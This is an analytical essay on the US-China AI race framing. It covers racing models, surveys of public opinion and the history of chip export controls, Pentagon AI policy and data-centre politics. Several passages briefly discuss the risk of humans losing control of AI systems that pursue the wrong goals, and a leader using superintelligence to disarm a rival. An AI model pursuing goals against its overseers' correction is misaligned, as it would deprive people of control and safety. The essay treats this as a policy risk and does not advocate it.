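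But a larger lead may not make the follower careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when a country will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report its finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A desperate follower may see a dangerous gamble as its only chance. If that is right, Anthropic's policy works best between countries that do not fear each other much, and Anthropic does not describe the United States and China that way.

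How long a lead lasts when it is used for safety depends on how much the safety measures slow the leader. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that meant losing 2 percent of the American advantage in compute, China would gain two or three days by the same catch-up calculation. The race would then be a poor reason to reject such rules. But a country with an eight-month lead would lose all of it by pausing alone for eight months.

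Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, now wants to use some of that time. He called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that America would lose ground. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei does not go far enough. He expects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is "nowhere near that long", so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

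Amodei and Lifland agree that a lead is worth having and worth using up on safety work. They disagree about how much of that work is left, and neither a model of racing nor a better measure of the gap can settle that question.

### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that a lead is worth much. They point out that the space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI competition has no such endpoint. A country could win it for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that if American politicians want that, they should say so openly.

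They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its followers too. OpenAI overtook Google by using the transformer, which Google had published. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Distillation and spying also spread knowledge, and companies in a hurry may guard their secrets badly.

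In business, they see little to keep customers with the leader, since customers can switch between models and often care more about price or speed than about having the most capable one. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but think the government should weigh it against other goals, as it does for medicines or cars.

Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest one. It still wants a lead because it expects a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI. It also expects armed forces to put new abilities to use within weeks. Kyle Chan's hacking example suggests that a short lead can matter even if it never brings a lasting victory. Arbel and Tokson's point about customers does not address that case.

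Supporters of export controls can also reply that the leaks should be stopped. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies spread slowly. Countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. Anthropic thinks AI is similar because it depends on chips. Arbel and Tokson answer that o1 shifted the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate.

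The record fits parts of both accounts. On Epoch's index, the gap was unusually small when R1 appeared, as one would expect if other developers had learned from o1, but it grew again during 2025. Knowledge spread fast enough to keep Chinese developers close, but they did not stay level.

Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson's argument. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let the follower catch up once its own systems start improving themselves. Even a temporary lead could be decisive, though, if the leader could disarm its rival within the six months. Arbel and Tokson accept that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. Their main objection to racing for it is that nobody yet knows how to control it.

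### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of superintelligence more seriously and still oppose racing. In their October 2026 paper they describe three dangers. The United States might lose the race it had encouraged, the race might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of what they built.

Rendall and colleagues see several routes to war. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. Each side could also overestimate its chances, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If one country seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage, its rival might attack while it still could. They doubt that China or the United States would start a war over a technology that officials might dismiss as science fiction, but they think war would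 be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

The political scientist James Fearon has argued that even superintelligence would have difficulty overcoming the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, a decisive advantage is less likely and states have less reason to attack first. But Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make leaders quick to fire.

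The assumption that makes a lead valuable also implies a greater danger of losing control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that an intelligence explosion would increase this danger because AI would develop very quickly and with less caution. If a lead of months would be decisive, people would also have only months to notice and correct a system that pursues the wrong goals.

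Aschenbrenner would reply that a country with a healthy lead can slow down at that point. Rendall and colleagues think his plan requires too much to go right. China would have to refrain from attacking while America built superintelligence. America would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares enough about safety to do so. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

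People who favour racing can answer that restraint does not remove these dangers if China builds superintelligence anyway. This is a reasonable objection to pausing alone with no plan for China, but a weaker one to Rendall and colleagues' proposal to share solutions to safety problems, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would be harder if they also made AI more capable.

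### How a race could create itself

A security dilemma can arise even if neither country wants to dominate the other. Suppose the United States restricts chip sales to protect its lead. China sees this as an attempt to hold it back and spends more on its own chips. American officials see that spending as proof of China's ambitions and tighten the restrictions. Each step may be defensive, but the other side cannot be sure, partly because the same chips can be used to run a hospital system or plan an attack. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

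Arbel and Tokson think talk can start this cycle. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows how this could work in theory. Each of two firms would stop if it expected the other to stop, but suspects its rival may be of a kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and at high levels rational firms are very likely to stop. An official who declares that America will win no matter what is telling China that America will never stop. If China believes it, trust could fall too low for restraint to be possible.

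But the model does not show that Chinese leaders listen to such speeches. They may care more about chip controls, military budgets and what American models can do, all of which would worry them even if no American used the word "race". China's push to make its own chips also began before the controls. Its 2017 AI plan alarmed Americans such as Eric Schmidt, so at the start much of the influence ran from Beijing to Washington.

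The best evidence for the self-fulfilling argument would be internal Chinese documents in which officials cite American race talk as a reason to pursue AGI or relax safety rules. A change in Chinese policy after a shift in American language could also help, if chip controls and American models had barely changed at the time. A general increase in Chinese AI spending would be weak evidence, since China has many other reasons to spend. The secondhand remark about safety guardrails from the Shanghai meeting is a small piece of evidence of the right kind.

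The self-fulfilling argument's prediction about AGI has not come true so far. After almost nine years of American race talk, China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentioned AGI in half a sentence. The talk may still have strengthened China's desire for its own chips, or it may need more time to have the predicted effect. People who make the argument should say how long, because otherwise they can explain away Chinese restraint as easily as Aschenbrenner can.

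## Surveys and an experiment on how people respond to the race framing

Talk of a race can help create one only if it changes what people want or do. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of such talk on 2,000 Americans for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and they published the results in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment, in which randomly chosen groups read different messages about an arms race with China.

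Everyone first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", with both countries spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, hacking and propaganda. One group read nothing more, and each of the other groups read a short news article. The nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The risk article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely. The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

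Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other).

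Only the risk article had a clear effect, lowering support for investment in military AI. The nationalist article did not noticeably raise that support, and none of the articles changed support for cooperation much.

GovAI reports the fall as 27 percent but does not say what the percentage is of. GovAI's *Appendix C*, which contains the study's additional results, has no table for this effect. It gives several other effects in points on the answer scale, so the figure most likely means a fall of 0.27 points. If neighbouring answers are one point apart, the fall is equivalent to about one reader in four moving down one step, for example from agreeing to being neutral. This is a modest effect, much smaller than a loss of 27 percentage points in support would be.

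Everyone in the experiment, including the people who read no article, was also told at the start that an arms race was beginning, so the results don't show how people would have answered without hearing about one. The nationalist article may have failed to change people's views because the introduction had already changed them. Oddly, the same warning of war had a clear effect when it was attributed to Musk but not when it was attributed to Hawking. With about 500 people in each group, this could be chance, or readers may have reacted to the speaker or to the more hopeful tone of the Hawking article.

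The result dates from 2018, when ChatGPT did not exist, the United States had not yet restricted chip sales to China, and few Americans could have named a Chinese AI company. A warning of war over AI might have more effect today, or less if people have heard it too often.

### Newer experiments

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a more recent randomized online experiment, in which researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and people with a college education, and the researchers think nationalism probably explains it. *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, which appears to be the registration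 of the same experiment, gives a planned sample of 2,400 participants.

This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of the self-fulfilling argument. It supports one small step in that argument, that hearing about the rivalry can make Chinese citizens more willing to help Chinese firms by sharing personal data, which AI companies can use to build better products. But participants only said what they would share and did not have to share it. They were also ordinary internet users, who do not decide whether China pursues AGI.

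America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked Americans about the pace of AI development before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Afterwards, 33 percent preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The project calls this a "14% increase", which could mean a rise of 14 percentage points, from 19 percent, or a rise of 14 percent over the earlier figure, from about 29 percent.

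Mentioning China may have persuaded some people to favor faster development, whereas the nationalist article of 2018 did not persuade people to favor military investment. But the project had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, and some people may have changed their answer because the pollster seemed to expect it. Even after hearing about China, two-thirds did not choose the fastest development.

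The effect of a warning may also depend on what it is about. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. The survey described six military uses of AI, from giving officers advice to killing without human approval. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents consider military AI a strategic necessity because it is dangerous. Similarly, Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI weapons depended on other nations developing them first.

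These are correlations, so they do not contradict the 2018 experiment, in which a warning about war reduced support for military spending. But they suggest that general alarm about AI will not necessarily turn people against an arms race. Someone who thinks AI is powerful enough to be frightening may conclude that their own army should have it. In all nine countries, however, fully autonomous killing had the least support of the six uses.

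### Leadership on its own

Polls that ask only about American leadership find that most people want it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). About 72 percent gave a score of 6 or more, and 37 percent gave a 10. The figures were almost the same when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader.

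RAND, which paid for the survey from its own income and donations, concluded that the public shared the view in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan that AI is a contest the country must win. The answers do not establish this, because a person can think it very important to lead in medicine without believing that there is a race in medicine or wanting to drop the safety rules for new drugs. RAND also did not mention any downside to leading, so respondents had little reason to give a low score.

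RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. It infers that dislike of a Chinese lead reflects general feelings about China more than anything to do with AI. People's actions can also differ from their survey answers. DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's app stores after its release in January 2025, only months before RAND's survey.

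Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In it, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The total of 77 percent is close to RAND's 72 percent, and it is a better comparison than the 43 percent because RAND's figure also included people only just above the middle of the scale. The two polls therefore give no good reason to think that opinion changed in the year between them.

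The same survey asked who was ahead. Pew Research Center offered three answers and "not sure", and varied the order of the two countries between respondents so that neither gained from being listed first.

| | China more advanced | US more advanced | About equal | Not sure | US leadership extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 12% | 18% | 33% | 43% |
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% | 54% |
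| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 16% | 32% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 14% | 37% | 36% |

Every overall test of models in 2026 put the best American model ahead, yet Americans were three times as likely to name China as to name the United States. They answered before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so they were not reacting to the alarm over that model. Some may have been thinking of robots or factories, where China leads. People who use chatbots were as likely as others to name China.

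The belief dates back to at least 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked some respondents to rate American AI research against that of other industrialized countries and asked others to rate China's. Forty-six percent of the first group called American research above average or the best in the world, while 52 percent of the second group said the same of Chinese research. Pew asked a different question, so the difference between the figures does not measure how far opinion has moved. But when officials warned the public that China might catch up, many people already thought it had.

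Pew found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe that China is ahead, but less likely to think American leadership very important. Women differ from men in the same way. These figures compare groups, so an individual Democrat who believes China is ahead may still care more about leadership than one who does not. But they suggest that correcting the public's view of the gap would not necessarily change how much people want to win.

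Age makes an even larger difference. Only 26 percent of adults under 30 thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 56 percent of those aged 65 or over.

### Leadership against safety

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

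Swartz, the firm's head of product, does not say how large the majority was. The question also included the word "potentially", and voters may discount a loss that is only possible. But if Astral Codex Ten's estimate that rules would have a 1 or 2 percent effect on the race is right, the question overstated their effect.

Change Research had found a similar majority in March 2025, among 2,299 voters, for stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive globally. A majority in the same survey also wanted to keep the American lead and slow down Chinese AI. In an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, reported by Time, 63 percent of voters wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Daniel Colson, who heads the institute, concluded from its polling that voters did not see stopping AI as an option but did not want to give companies free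 rein either. Voters with these views could support both chip controls and safety rules, roughly the combination Jake Sullivan and Amodei want.

Other polls asked people to rate goals separately. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half felt that way about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that members of both parties gave similar answers on human control but disagreed more about competition with other countries.

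In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Even among Republicans, who care more about leading, 54 percent said too fast. These answers suggest that the public does not want AI developed at top speed to win a race. But a person can rate both human control and competition as very important, so separate ratings do not show which one they would give up.

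In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, 86 percent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Asked what American companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The question about safety standards did not mention China, and some of the 86 percent might have hesitated if it had.

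| Poll | Date and sample | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 Americans | US leadership alone | 72% scored it 6 or more out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | US leadership alone | 43% extremely or very important |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Several goals, rated separately | Human control well ahead of competing with China |
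| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, adults | Safety standards against speed | 86% for standards |
| Swartz, for Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules against the lead over China | A majority for rules |

Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported in the news outlet Semafor that a March 2026 poll found more widespread support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright than for the belief that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll, represents musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. It would gain from stricter copyright rules, just as OpenAI would gain from looser ones. The poll's result deserves little weight alone, but it agrees with that of AP-NORC, which does not represent artists.

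The polls show fairly clearly that most Americans want to lead in AI and that a larger share insists on safety. They don't show how much of the lead Americans would give up for safety, because no pollster asked them to choose between, say, a year's delay and a Chinese model that could break into American power stations. The answer could also depend on whether people trust China to show restraint. America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 66 percent of Democrats. People with this view may want safety rules at home and still oppose a treaty.

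### Seven countries, including China

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences more carefully with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages that differ in several ways at once, so researchers can work out how much each feature matters. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in the United States, China, Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, with at least 2,000 in each country.

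Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposed rules for AI: three about workplaces, three about policing and three about warfare. A proposal could aim to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Each proposal combined these features at random, so if people chose proposals with one feature more often, that feature must have attracted them.

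Across all countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This difference understates their preference, because about 43 percent of pairs had two proposals with the same aim, so people could not choose between aims. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. A proposal's aim affected people's choices about four times as much as who wrote the rules or whether the rules were international.

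Americans were among those who favoured safety most strongly. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 percent. This is weak evidence that Chinese people put safety ahead of innovation, and no evidence of the reverse. Support for regulating AI in general was as high in China as anywhere.

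People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, which finds that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. If they are right, citizens of the two leading AI powers may be less willing to share control because they have more to lose. That would make it harder to win public support in either country for an agreement between them, even among people who want AI to be safe.

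The preference for safety was as strong for warfare as for workplaces and policing, although a military rival is the usual reason for putting speed first. But the proposals did not mention China, the United States or a race. They set safety against innovation, which people may value for cheaper goods or better medicine. A fuller test would use the same proposals and tell half the respondents that a rival country was catching up.

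In other surveys, Chinese respondents are very optimistic about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. The article adds that many Chinese people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and warns that a rush to adopt AI out of fear of being left behind can look like optimism to outsiders.

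People can also be optimistic about AI without being enthusiastic about a race. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* found that 80 percent of students agreed that AI would do more good than harm. According to a forum version of the survey, 60.7 percent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Some of these students may later work in Chinese laboratories or ministries, but they are not yet making decisions there.

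### Officials are not in the samples

None of these surveys shows how the race framing affects the people who set AI policy. Officials read intelligence reports, talk to company leaders and answer for the consequences if China gets ahead. They might respond more strongly than the public to a warning about China, or they might have heard such warnings so often that they no longer react. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Senior officials usually belong to that group, but most people in it have never made decisions about AI.

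Politicians' public statements differ from the polls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, saying at a Senate hearing in May 2025 that "America has to beat China in the AI race". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also wanted to beat China. According to Ortutay and Sanders, Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, but 67 percent of respondents in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. In September 2026, Zapler's *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* listed AI, tariffs and the war with Iran among the issues on which Trump had taken positions at odds with voters.

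Politicians can ignore such opinions if few people vote on them. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Voters who want stricter rules but trust neither party to write them give neither much reason to act. Telling a pollster that you care about AI is weak evidence that you would change your vote over it, though the Human Artistry Campaign calls AI a "vote-moving issue". The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are stronger evidence that people will act on some AI issues, but those voters were deciding about power bills, water and pollution near their homes, not the lead over China.

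The influence may also run from officials to the public. Trump has said that the United States must have the most powerful AI systems, and Republicans are 20 percentage points more likely than Democrats to call American leadership extremely or very important. Republicans may have adopted his view, or he may be expressing one they already held. A single poll cannot show which, and a later poll showing public support for the race would be poor evidence that officials were merely following public opinion.

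An experiment could test officials more directly. Researchers could give half of the congressional staff in a study a briefing on an AI bill that describes China's progress as a race, and give the other half the same facts without that language. If staff who read the race version recommended weaker safety rules than the others did, the framing would have changed their advice. But staff who knew researchers were watching might answer more carefully than they would in a private meeting with a senator.

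## What the race framing did to spending, trade and regulation

Polls and experiments don't cover the officials who decide on chips, weapons and AI laws, but those officials often give their reasons in public. These reasons can be pretexts, so it helps to compare cases where two governments gave the same reason and then did different things. Chip exports are the clearest example.

### Selling chips to China

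When the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, the Commerce Department cited China's use of such chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, and did not mention a race. Jake Sullivan had given a broader reason in his speech three weeks earlier, calling for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces much of the work on the controls to a few people, including Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, whose careers had overlapped at a Georgetown research centre and the White House science office. Matheny had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford, so his concerns had not been limited to China.

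The Trump administration kept the ban on the best chips but changed direction several times on the next best.

| Date | Decision | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20, designed to stay within the earlier limits | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's stronger H200, instead of a presumption of refusal | Looser |
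| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the July 2025 decision as a quiet reversal of one made only three months earlier. Also in July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. David Sacks and other officials saw no contradiction, because they thought America would win by getting the world, including China, to depend on its chips.

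The Trump administration had other reasons to allow chip sales to China. Trump wanted the government to take a share of the revenue, 15 percent for the H20 and later 25 percent for the H200, and he wanted a trade deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for cars, aircraft and missiles, and would stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its own export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China's hold over these metals gave the administration a reason to relax technology controls regardless of its views on AI.

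ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that under the loosened restrictions, the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000, although the Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

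An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same speed at 8-bit operations, so the approved chips come to at least 0.88 million H100-equivalents. That is as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026, and more than two-fifths of China's total stock at the end of 2025. The earlier catch-up calculation suggests that China's lag would have shrunk by only one or two months if all the chips had arrived. They would have had a much larger effect on how many customers Chinese companies could serve.

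Nvidia says it made only limited shipments and has now stopped them, despite the approvals. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributes to its effort to build its own chips. If he is right, Beijing is giving up computing power now to be independent later. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would win everything, would be unlikely to do that. But Bessent was defending the administration's policy, and a lack of orders makes the licences look harmless. The licences' strict conditions may also have put buyers off.

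### The rule of November 2026

The newest controls cover rented chips. Chinese developers could not import Nvidia's best chips, but could legally use them over the internet in a data centre in Malaysia. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule took effect on 19 November.

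The government said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, a problem it had long known about. A bill to cover remote access had already passed the House, and the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, since 2024. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

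The race with China had been a reason for such a rule all along, so it cannot explain the rule's timing. The scandal is a better explanation. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held off earlier to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," Trump said.

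The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, normally writes export control rules. But BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule on remote access. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen. The Treasury and the Commerce Department both belonged to an administration committed to winning the race, but they had been arguing in public about what to restrict and when.

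Some in Congress want tighter controls on chips. ABC News lists Senate proposals to let Congress review chip licences, to track chips after their sale, and to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions. Bessent said on 20 November that sales of Nvidia's older chips needed no further limits.

### One race, opposite policies

Biden's and Trump's officials agreed that the United States was in a race with China and had to win it. Biden's officials concluded that America should therefore withhold chips from China, while several of Trump's officials concluded that it should sell them. The race framing alone implies neither policy. The decision also depends on what officials count as winning, how soon they think China could make good chips without American help, and how much harm they expect a dispute over chips to do in other areas.

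People who believe AGI is near have reason to withhold chips from China, while those who believe it is distant have reason to sell them, especially if a ban would drive Chinese customers to Huawei. Arguing over who is tougher on China obscures these disagreements about technology and markets, which people can investigate.

Biden and Trump also regulated AI differently while pursuing the same race with China. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, while his administration was trying to keep as large a lead as possible. Trump revoked the order in the name of the race, but in September 2026 he agreed on voluntary safety standards with the leading companies.

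Biden's and Trump's policies may also have differed because each administration listened to different people. Transformer traces Biden's policy to advisers from research groups that worried about catastrophic risk, and Trump's to appointees with ties to technology investors. Sriram Krishnan came from Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Michael Kratsios from the Pentagon contractor Scale AI. These ties suggest that officials held their policy views before they joined the government and that both groups could use the race to defend them, though they don't show that anyone acted in bad faith.

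Still, the framing seems to have ruled out some policies, so it is more useful for predicting what American governments will reject than what they will adopt. Neither administration let China buy the best chips or tried to slow down American developers, and both encouraged companies to build more data centres at home.

### Military spending

The race framing should matter most at the Pentagon, since armed forces exist to compete with rivals. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. Two years later the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

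That is an increase of two and a quarter times, less than half of what the commission wanted. It also left AI with about 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's $842 billion request for 2024, which does not suggest that the generals expected AI to decide the next war. The 2026 request had $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but that covers aircraft and vessels as well as software, so it cannot be compared with the earlier figures.

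China was one of several causes of the growth. Language models became much more useful in those years, and the war in Ukraine showed what cheap drones could do. Most armed forces would have bought more AI for these reasons alone.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is stronger evidence that race thinking changes how officials treat risk. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which speed wins. He wanted an "AI-first" force that would start using new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

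Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also trade safety for speed, but the team that is behind has the most reason to do so. Hegseth made that trade for the United States, which was ahead in models and perhaps in military AI, though too little is public to be sure about the latter. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warned in 2023 that mutual suspicion would push both countries into using untested systems. The strategy does not prove him right, because a department can buy quickly and still test carefully, but 30 days is a short time to find out how a new model behaves in a command post.

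### The AI Action Plan and data centres

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on the race more openly than any other American policy. In it, the administration cited the race as its reason for proposing to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres and power plants, discourage states from regulating AI, and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

Much of what the Trump administration justified by the AI race would have appealed to it anyway. Trump had promised more oil, gas and coal long before he talked much about AI, and he declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office. Republicans have wanted lighter regulation of business for decades. But Biden, who held both preferences less strongly, also offered federal land for AI data centres in his last week as president, which suggests that the race, or at least AI companies' demand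 for electricity, had some influence of its own.

Although the administration thought it was in a race, it did not treat all safety work as a handicap. The plan also calls for research into how AI models work internally and how people can keep them under control. It asks for screening of synthetic DNA orders so that nobody can easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus.

The race framing carried little weight with voters who would have to live near data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

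These places are not typical of the country, because people organise ballot measures where they are already angry. But the votes show a weakness in using the race to justify building data centres. Any benefit of beating China goes to the whole country, while the noise and higher bills stay in one town, so a voter who wants America to win may still want the data centre built elsewhere. If enough towns vote this way, they could slow American AI more than any safety law has so far.

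### California and the fight over state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have been the first American law to require companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Opponents warned that it would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so the public might feel safe while smaller models did serious damage.

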